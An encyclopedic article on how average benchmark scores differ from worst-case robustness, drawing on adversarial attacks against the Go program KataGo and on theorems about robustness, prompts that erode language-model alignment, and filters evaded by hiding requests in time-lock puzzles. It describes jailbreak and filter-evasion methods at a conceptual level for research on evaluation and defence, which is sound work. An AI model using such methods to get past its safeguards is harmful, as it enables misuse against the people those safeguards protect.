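# Average-case capability metrics and worst-case robustness in AI evaluation

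## What average scores and worst-case tests measure

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's average-case performance is the score to expect when tasks come from a fixed collection, such as exam questions, programming problems or games against a set group of opponents. Its worst-case robustness is the score to expect when someone who wants the system to fail chooses the task. Rankings of AI systems mostly use averages, but many safety claims depend on the worst case, because someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon will reword the request until something works.

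If gains in average performance also brought robustness, developers could protect AI systems against attack simply by making them more capable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on the board game Go, where the best programs have outplayed every human for years. It found unusually clear evidence that strong average performance in Go did not bring robustness.

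### One system, two scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a rule for marking the answers. Write s(x) for a system's score on task x, running from 0 to 1, and p(x) for the share of the test that x makes up. Average-case performance is an expectation over that distribution:

A = Σ p(x) · s(x)

Worst-case robustness is a minimum. Let S be the set of inputs, or opponents, that a stated adversary could choose:

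W = min s(x), for x in S

The worst-case score W does not depend on the weights p(x). A total failure that occurs once in a million ordinary tasks lowers the average score A by a millionth, but it lowers W to zero if the adversary can find the task and submit it.

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what access, skill and budget they have, and what they are trying to achieve. The budget covers the queries, computation, money or expert time they may use. Calling a system "robust" without naming a threat model conveys very little, since the same chatbot may resist a curious teenager for an afternoon but fail against a team of specialists with a month to work on it.

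For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the failure that gets the most attention is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are everything a company uses to block misuse of a deployed system, including training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, account monitoring, and limits on access. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". It is more serious than a one-off jailbreak because the attacker only has to discover it once and can then reuse it.

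Testers look for worst-case failures by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which an attack achieves its goal within a stated budget. If testers try a technique on 200 harmful requests and get usable help on 30, the rate is 15%.

An attack success rate is an average over requests for a fixed attack, so it gives only a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers may miss a weakness that another method or a larger budget would reveal. The rate also depends heavily on whether testers use a static attack, fixed in advance, or an adaptive attack, adjusted to the particular defence. In Go, the results of the two differed greatly.

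### Elo ratings and exploitability

Where systems compete head to head, the average usually takes the form of an Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that differences between ratings predict scores. If a player rates d points above an opponent, the expected score (wins plus half of draws, as a share of games) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Inverting the formula gives the rating gap d for an expected score E: d = 400 · log10(E / (1 − E)).

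Suppose a player scores 90% against each of nine pool members, which puts its rating 400 · log10(9), or about 382 points, above theirs. Suppose also that a tenth strategy, which nobody in the pool uses, beats this player 95% of the time and loses every game to everyone else. As long as that strategy stays outside the pool, it doesn't affect the player's rating. Adding it to the pool lowers the player's mean score to (9 × 0.90 + 0.05) / 10, or 81.5%, which is still a dominant record. With 99 ordinary opponents and the same exploiter, the mean would be 89.15%, though the worst-case score is 5% in both pools.

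Refitting the ratings does not fix this, because one number per player cannot represent results that form a cycle. If every pair plays equally often and the nine ordinary members are evenly matched, the best Elo fit puts the player 238 points above the nine and the exploiter 377 points below them. That 615-point gap implies that the player will score 97% against the exploiter, but the true figure is 5%.

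Game theory has a measure that does register the tenth strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a result it can guarantee with perfect play, known as the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, compared with that value:

exploitability = (best opponent's expected result) − (value of the game to that opponent)

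If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players draw lots for who goes first, the game's value is 0.5 by symmetry. Our player's exploitability is then at least 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, out of a possible 0.5. It could be higher, because an eleventh strategy might do better still. Go has around 10^172 possible states, far too many to compute the best opponent exactly. Researchers can instead train an opponent and see how often it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

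### A superhuman program that loses to a beginner

Wang and colleagues did this to KataGo, at the time the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned Go mainly by playing itself, over tens of millions of games. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves, and more visits make it stronger but slower.

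Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of KataGo's network without search at about 2,738 on the goratings.org scale, the level of a weak professional. The top human then stood at 3,845. With eight visits per move the estimate rose to 3,063, and with 512 it rose to about 4,500. They considered anything beyond 128 visits superhuman. Few of these figures come from games against people. The estimate starts from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and works down through matches between programs. In one match, KataGo without search won 27 of 3,200 games, which implies a gap of about 823 points. Adding these gaps assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by a predictable margin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. It is probably fair among ordinary KataGo networks, but their main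 result shows that it can fail badly outside them.

Under their modest threat model, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights, and KataGo stayed frozen throughout. Wang and colleagues started a small network from random weights and trained it on games against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that its opponent would play the way it did. Training began against old, weak versions of KataGo. As the win rate rose, training moved to stronger versions and later to versions with more search.

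The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It took a corner and scattered stones elsewhere, and KataGo passed too early, ending the game when the formal scoring rules favoured the adversary. After KataGo's last move, its network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

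The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned a quite different attack. It induces KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo's network often predicts victory with over 99% confidence until a move or so before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary beat the patched KataGo in all 1,048 games without search and in 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games, which puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.47 or more out of a possible 0.5, if each side plays each colour equally often.

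The same adversary is bad at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. Wang and colleagues also left it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Like the tenth strategy in the worked example, it beats the champion but loses to nearly everybody else. A human can use the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the game records and won 14 of 15 games, without computer help, against the strongest KataGo bot on the server. Pelrine then won again after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

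Greater strength gave KataGo some protection. An older network without search lost every game to two crude scripted attacks, one of which plays random legal moves. The newer network without search lost fewer than half its games to the best scripted attack, and a handful of visits per move stopped all of the scripted attacks from working well. More search also helped somewhat against the cyclic adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, over 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search a billion visits for the saving move in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

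### Three attempts at a defence

This vulnerability proved hard to fix. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which a system trains on attacked examples so that it resists similar attacks. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win one game in 50 against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. A test that used only the original adversary would have missed the remaining vulnerability.

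In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to defend Go programs against adversarial attacks. They reasoned that Go should be a favourable setting for robustness because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and resisting attack doesn't conflict with playing well in a purely competitive game. They also had a known weakness to fix, one that a novice can learn to avoid in a few minutes.

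Since nobody can compute exploitability in Go, researchers used three measures they could test. A program is "human-robust" if an opponent cannot push it into game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would consistently avoid. Its training-compute robustness is the computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate. For a 50% win rate, this can never exceed the computation used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half the time. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the losses disappear as the program searches more during play.

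They tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on cyclic positions, which by then also included new examples from online players. The second was an arms race in which they retrained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the result, and repeated the process nine times. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives their results and their estimates of each program's strength in normal play. The best human rating on record was then 3,877.

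| Program | Estimated Elo (visits per move) | Win rate of an adversary trained against it | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 5,124 (4,096) | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 3,951 (64) | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,967 (64) | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
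| Nine-round arms race | 5,017 (4,096) | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 3,974 (65,536) | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The Elo figures refer to different amounts of search, so they show that each program reaches a superhuman level, not which one is best. (The 10% for the undefended program is lower than the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training cost higher.)

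The arms race only slightly reduced ordinary playing strength. Its final program rates 107 points below undefended KataGo, which beats it in 66% of games. At moderate search, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to adversaries it had already faced. But the ninth adversary, which came after the last round of defence, beat it. An adversary trained without access to the intermediate rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the computation that went into the defended program. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. The defences therefore gave real but partial protection, and Tseng and colleagues say they increased the computation needed for an attack.

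Training the adversary against the vision transformer took more than four times as much compute in total as training the program itself, because the transformer had a short training run. By that measure, the program was not easy to beat. The experiment does rule out convolutional networks as the only cause of the weakness. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also tracked the program through its training and found that as it got stronger in normal play, it became more vulnerable to that adversary. The same happened to a control program with a convolutional network. This is the strongest evidence in either paper against the idea that average gains produce robustness, although it comes from one adversary and two training runs.

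Every defended program failed by human standards, since an amateur can parry these attacks practically every time. Most of the new attacks were cyclic again, with a differently shaped group inside the ring. One adversary used a new kind of attack and won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

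KataGo plays Go very well but does not learn to handle rings, and its developer explained why in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of its work. Fights involving a ring differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the state of the enclosed group and much else, so the number of distinct situations is vast. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly and almost never produces rings. What the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings. Each adversary then settles, somewhat arbitrarily, on one or two of the many remaining flaws. This explanation is consistent with the finding that every patch worked against the attack it was built for but failed against a variant.

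### KataGo since 2024

Later work has made a little progress. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, interleaved convolutional and transformer layers in one network and trained it on a million human games. It won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo opponents, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network. In 24 recorded games of the cyclic adversary, the measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Average strength and robustness both improved in this case. However, the recorded games are a static attack, and KataGo's history shows that a good result against a static attack may mean little once someone trains a new adversary.

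The same caution applies outside Go. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defences for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Each defence faced 432 versions of one learned attack, which differed only in their training settings. The versions that did most damage mostly differed from one defence to another. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one system and reuses it on a second will therefore tend to overrate the second system's robustness.

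KataGo itself adopted transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, says the new networks are significantly stronger, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. Those gains are in normal play and don't show whether a newly trained adversary can beat the networks. The earlier transformer experiment is a reason not to assume the answer.

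In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, in a match unlike the cyclic attacks. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin received a two-stone head start, which gave him an opening lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. That game was a quiet contest over territory, without the big capturing fight that a cyclic attack needs. Shin played well and won narrowly with his two-stone head start, whereas Pelrine used a cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The difference between those results is a fair illustration of the gap between average-case and worst-case performance.

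### From Go to language models

A mean benchmark score gives almost no weight to rare inputs, whether they are Go positions or prompts, but an attacker can choose those inputs. For language models as for Go programs, stopping last year's attack shows only that a defence works against that attack. Language models also seem likely to be weakest where their training data are thin, as KataGo is with rings of stones, though this needs evidence from language models.

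The win rates against Go programs do not carry over to language models. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that plays as it does. Language models instead learn mostly from human text. Only red-team tests of deployed systems can establish how well current models resist jailbreaks.

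An adversary in Go also has a single goal, and the rules for counting points settle whether it won. People can misuse a model for many purposes, from writing phishing emails to making pathogens, and a model that is hard to misuse for one may be easy to misuse for another. Someone also has to judge whether an answer gave real help. One grader might count a set of instructions with one wrong step as a success, while another might count it as a failure, so an attack success rate depends partly on the grader.

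Go is also symmetric. Both players choose from the same kind of moves, and a perfect player would break even or better, which gives exploitability a natural zero. A chatbot and its attacker have different moves and different aims, so there is no agreed value to measure against. The attacker can write anything, which is far more freedom than a Go player has. But the model can decline to answer, which a Go program cannot do. A model that refused everything would be perfectly robust to misuse but useless. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. The wider attack surface supports their argument. The option of refusing weakens it somewhat, although refusing makes the model less useful.

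The biggest difference may be that both Go papers assume a frozen target, while a company that runs a chatbot can watch for attacks, close accounts and change the model. In February 2024, for example, KataGo's developer patched the program by adding positions from two of the new adversaries to its training. By May the win rate of one had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other, which had been winning 91% at 512 visits, lost all of its 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then needed the equivalent of 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor to adapt an older adversary to the patched program. Across their nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. At that ratio, a defender who sees each attack soon after it appears could do well.

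An attacker can train without being detected. The cyclic adversary needed about a million training games, which a commercial service might well notice, but it played them against a downloadable copy of KataGo. Without further training, it then won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, both at superhuman settings. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack on an open system and use it against a closed one.

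## Theoretical results on average and worst-case performance

The Go experiments show that a system can have an excellent average and a terrible worst case, but not whether this had to happen. A good worst-case score across all the tasks in a test guarantees a good average on that test, because a minimum never exceeds an average over the same inputs. It is harder to say whether a good average implies a good worst case, and the theorems on this question depend on particular assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker.

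### Transitive and cyclic results

In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy beats one rival and loses to the other. All three therefore get equal Elo ratings, which predict a 50% score in every match, even though the winner is certain whenever two different strategies meet. A player who always picks rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the highest possible. Always picking paper or scissors is equally exploitable. A player who picks at random among the three scores 50% against everybody, so it has the same rating but an exploitability of zero.

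Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed how to separate what ratings capture from what they miss. They start from a full table of win probabilities and turn each probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Let a(i, j) be the log odds that player i beats player j, and let r(i) be player i's average log odds over the whole pool. Then

a(i, j) = [r(i) − r(j)] + c(i, j)

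The bracketed term is the transitive part, which a rating can express, and the remainder, c(i, j), is the cyclic part. An Elo rating reproduces the table exactly only if the log odds around every trio of players, a(i, j) + a(j, k) + a(k, i), add up to zero. In a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors where the usual winner of each matchup wins 90% of the time, the log odds are log 9, or about 2.2, for the favored player and −2.2 for the other. Every player therefore averages zero, so the whole table is cyclic, and the sum around the trio is 6.6.

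Real Go programs also show cyclic behaviour. From a set of eight, Balduzzi and colleagues looked closely at two variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. One variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which proposes moves. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per player to describe cyclic behaviour gave the right favourite in all three.

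| Pairing | First player's actual win rate | Elo prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo v. policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

A game can have a cyclic part without containing a rock-paper-scissors loop. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the order is consistent, but Elo would predict from the first two results that A beats C 69% of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that most real games are like this, transitive but not additive.

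The same algebra applies to benchmarks. A model's score on a task equals the model's average skill, minus the task's average difficulty, plus a remainder. The averages fully determine the scores only when the remainder is always zero, which means that the gap in difficulty between any two tasks is the same for every model. Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed replacing the plain average with a game in which one player picks systems and an opponent picks the tasks that are hardest for them. Under this method, human players tied with the best programs on a suite of Atari video games. The result is closer to a worst-case score, but the opponent can pick only from tasks already in the benchmark, so the method can't reveal a weakness like KataGo's before someone finds the attack.

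### Accuracy at odds with robustness

A stronger claim is that a high average can rule out robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a task they designed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). A classifier has to guess a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its input is one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small, say 3/√d. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

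The attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η. When d is large, this is much too little to flip the strong feature, but it makes every weak feature correlate with the wrong label. The theorem limits robust accuracy to at most 19δ for a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy.

The proof is close to a counting argument. The strong feature is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and a 99% accurate classifier can afford only one error. When the two kinds of evidence disagree, it must therefore side with the weak features at least four times out of five. The attacker then creates that disagreement in the 95 cases where the strong feature is right, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them, or 19, correct. (It could gain something in the other five cases only by making more errors on ordinary inputs, which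 it can't afford.)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. In this task, raising average accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers accuracy under attack by 76 points, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, under slightly stricter conditions, a standard linear classifier trained in the ordinary way scores over 99% without an attack and under 1% with one. Training the same classifier on attacked examples produces the robust solution.

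Average and worst-case performance conflict here because the attacker can overwrite the most predictive evidence. Tsipras and colleagues assume this and don't prove that it holds for real image or language tasks. Harmful requests may well be different, because an attacker who wants a useful answer has to preserve the request's meaning but can change its wording freely. A model that judges by meaning therefore relies on something hard to overwrite, which puts it in a better position than a classifier that judges by typical wording.

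### The extra data that robustness needs

For some tasks, a classifier can be both accurate and robust but needs more data than accuracy alone requires. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. Each coordinate of θ has a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4). Whatever the value of d, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If an attacker may shift each coordinate by up to ε, a small constant, learning a classifier with at most 1% error takes on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, no learning method does appreciably better than chance against the attacker. Multiplying the number of dimensions by 100 therefore multiplies the data needed for robustness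 by roughly ten.

The lower bound holds because a few examples reveal little about θ. The noise is so large that the learner's best estimate of any single coordinate is a small number. Added up over thousands of coordinates, these weak estimates are enough to classify ordinary points well. But if each estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can cancel it in every coordinate, which leaves the learner with no usable information about the label.

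A change in the data can remove the gap. In a second task, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes the attack, so one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why robustness came early on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, their network learned to classify attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones, which fits a shortage of data. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise reports that the size of the gap depends on the distribution. These theorems can't be used to estimate how much text a robust chatbot would need, since prompts don't follow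 a known distribution and attackers don't limit themselves to small changes.

### The law of robustness

Model size has a theorem of its own. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by a model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that produced it. If L is small, a slight change to the input can't move the output far. For a model with m parameters that fits n training examples of dimension d, they proved that L is at least of the order of

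√(n·d / m)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for how closely the model fits. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels. A model with 60,000 parameters could fit them, but this rule gives it an L of around 28. Bringing L down to around 1 takes n·d parameters, or 47 million.

The theorem has three assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data with error below the noise level. The parameters must be of reasonable size and affect the output smoothly. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The proof uses isoperimetry to show that a fixed smooth function matches n noisy labels with probability at most about exp(−n·d / L²). A model with m parameters can represent roughly exp(m) meaningfully different functions. For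 even one of them to fit, m must be at least about n·d / L², which rearranges to the law.

Scale is therefore necessary for a smooth fit under these assumptions, but the law doesn't show that it is sufficient. The law gives a lower bound on L but no upper bound, so a huge model can be as erratic as a small one. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with about n·d parameters by placing a small bump at each training point, but training isn't guaranteed to find such a solution.

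Their estimate for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, suggests that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this highly speculative. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the original law's assumptions, including isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the original law with explicit constants, and its lower bound on L includes a factor of 1/512. This makes the proven minimum too small to matter on a dataset like MNIST, so the law is more useful for describing how robustness scales than for calculating specific values.

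Its application to language models is doubtful. A model that sees most of its training text only once may never fit that text below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that their conclusion need not hold if training stops early enough. Smoothness also describes resistance to jailbreaks poorly, because a jailbreak can be a long prompt that looks nothing like the plain request.

### Prompts that undo alignment

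Alignment here means training a language model to behave as its developers intend. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes an aligned model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a tiny weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. The paper scores behaviour from −1 to +1, so a small α gives a good average score.

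A prompt changes the weights through Bayes' rule. Text that the bad source is more likely to produce is evidence for the bad source, and the model continues accordingly. If each sentence of such text adds at least β to the log odds on average, then after k sentences the odds of the bad source have grown from about α to about α · e^(βk). Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of length

k = (1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

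sentences brings the model's expected score to within ε of the bad source's own level, or below it.

For models in Meta's Llama family, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If the values are 24 and 8, the bad source has a weight of about one in 26 billion, which no ordinary test would detect, but with ε at 0.1 the required prompt is only about three and a half sentences long. Making α another thousand times smaller adds less than one sentence. A developer could therefore improve average behaviour greatly and gain very little in the worst case.

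Other defences in the same framework also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't prevent the attack. Generating N answers and showing the best one adds log(N)/β sentences. Placing a fixed instruction before the user's text adds an amount proportional to the instruction's length. In conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more.

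Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using agreeableness as the behaviour. They predicted that the model would lose alignment after about three sentences, which roughly matched the result. Their estimate of β was five times higher than their estimate for the same model before alignment training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

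The theorem fails if training removes the behaviour, so that α is zero. It also requires a bad source that stays bad whatever the prompt, and a model that had learned to refuse after a run of harmful text might not contain one. The tested behaviours were attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Eliciting an attitude is different from eliciting correct technical help, which a model can give only if it has the knowledge.

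### Filters and cryptography

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that in some cases no efficient filter (a classifier that screens a model's prompts or answers) can work. Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the filter can't distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones, and so can't block them without also blocking innocent users.

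The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a set amount of computation to open. The attacker puts the harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. Only the model, not the filter, can run enough computation to open it. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the result extends to any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. Another theorem, which assumes a secure way of watermarking text, covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

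These results depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions. The time-lock puzzle, which dates from 1996, requires the solver to repeatedly square a number modulo n, the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but nobody else is assumed to be able to, even with many computers working in parallel. The secret-key version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the public-key version needs public-key encryption.

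Several hardness assumptions were refuted in 2026, but these were not. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the new algorithm doesn't speed up hard problems in general. The algorithm is also only slightly faster than exponential, and the best methods for factoring n were already far faster than that, so the refutation gives no obvious help in opening the puzzle.

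Factoring n would open the puzzle, because the factors are the shortcut. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in September 2026 the programmer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number, using the equivalent of about 30 years of computing on a single graphics processor. A puzzle can use a longer number, such as the 2,048-bit numbers common in encryption keys. Rumours in November that AI had broken RSA, the encryption system based on such numbers, were false, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

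The papers behind the rumours dealt with lattices, another basis for encryption. They matter here because Ball and colleagues mention newer time-lock puzzles built on a lattice problem. Anthropic had found a quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack for conventional computers, and no better attack, quantum or conventional, on unstructured lattices. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (September 2026) still lists repeated squaring among the standard constructions.

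No one has refuted the assumptions so far, but the exponential time hypothesis also went unrefuted for 27 years. If one of the assumptions were refuted, the theorem that uses it would lose its proof, though its conclusion might still be true.

### Attack costs and other defences

An existence proof does not establish how difficult an attack is in practice. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main filtering theorem is contrived, because it includes a routine solely to look for a puzzle and open it. They answer that contrived flaws have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. That precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't help estimate the queries, money or expertise needed to get past a particular company's filter. Wolf and colleagues come closer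 by giving a prompt length in sentences, but this leaves out how many attempts an attacker needs and how likely the company is to notice them.

Deployed defences also include more than a prompt filter. A company can read its own model's internal activity, which the theorem's filter can't do, and monitor accounts over time. It can also filter outputs. In the contrived example, an output filter can check the model's answer once the model has solved the puzzle and begun to respond in plain text.

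Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem against output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But in their construction, the harm is locked in a puzzle that takes exponentially long to open, so a person hoping to use the answer as a recipe couldn't read it either. The theorem fits harms that appear only when someone acts on the answer. Their example of a hard-to-judge answer is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a firm away from certain clients.

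The assumption most relevant to real products is that the filter is weaker than the model it guards. Companies can save money by using a weaker classifier as the filter, but a more capable model may be able to decode disguised requests that an unchanged classifier can't. A gain in average performance would then make the whole system less robust unless the company also improved the filter.

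## Experiments on model size and adversarial training

The theorems, including the law of robustness, don't settle how much robustness a developer gets in practice from a larger model or more defensive training. Researchers can test this by training models of several sizes with the same recipe and attacking them all in the same way. In these experiments, size alone has not reliably protected models. Adversarial training has helped models of every size, but mainly against attacks similar to those in the training data.

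### Red-teaming at three sizes

Anthropic ran an early version of this experiment on chatbots. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), it paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful responses from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and collected 38,961 attempts. Each size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model. The second was prompted with 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third generated 16 replies at a time and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in this case to produce replies that the same kind of scoring model rated highly.

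Only the RLHF version became harder to attack as it grew, according to the scoring model's ratings. RLHF had trained the chatbot to maximise those ratings, which weakens the evidence. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any version, but they may be too noisy to show one. When reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, their agreement on how well each attack had worked was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

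The sample conversations gave little or no protection, although they had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with fixed prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who can change approach during a conversation.

### How adversarial training works

Researchers have studied adversarial training for longest in image classifiers. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average error, or loss, on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for

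min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier, L is the loss and S is the set of changes that an attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs, S usually lets each pixel shift by up to 8/255 of its range, which people barely notice. The formula combines an average with a worst case. The expectation E runs over ordinary images, and the maximum picks the most damaging change to each one.

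Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. It takes a batch of images, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this several times. It then updates the network on the altered images with their correct labels. For the next batch, it computes new alterations against the updated network. With ten nudges per image, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

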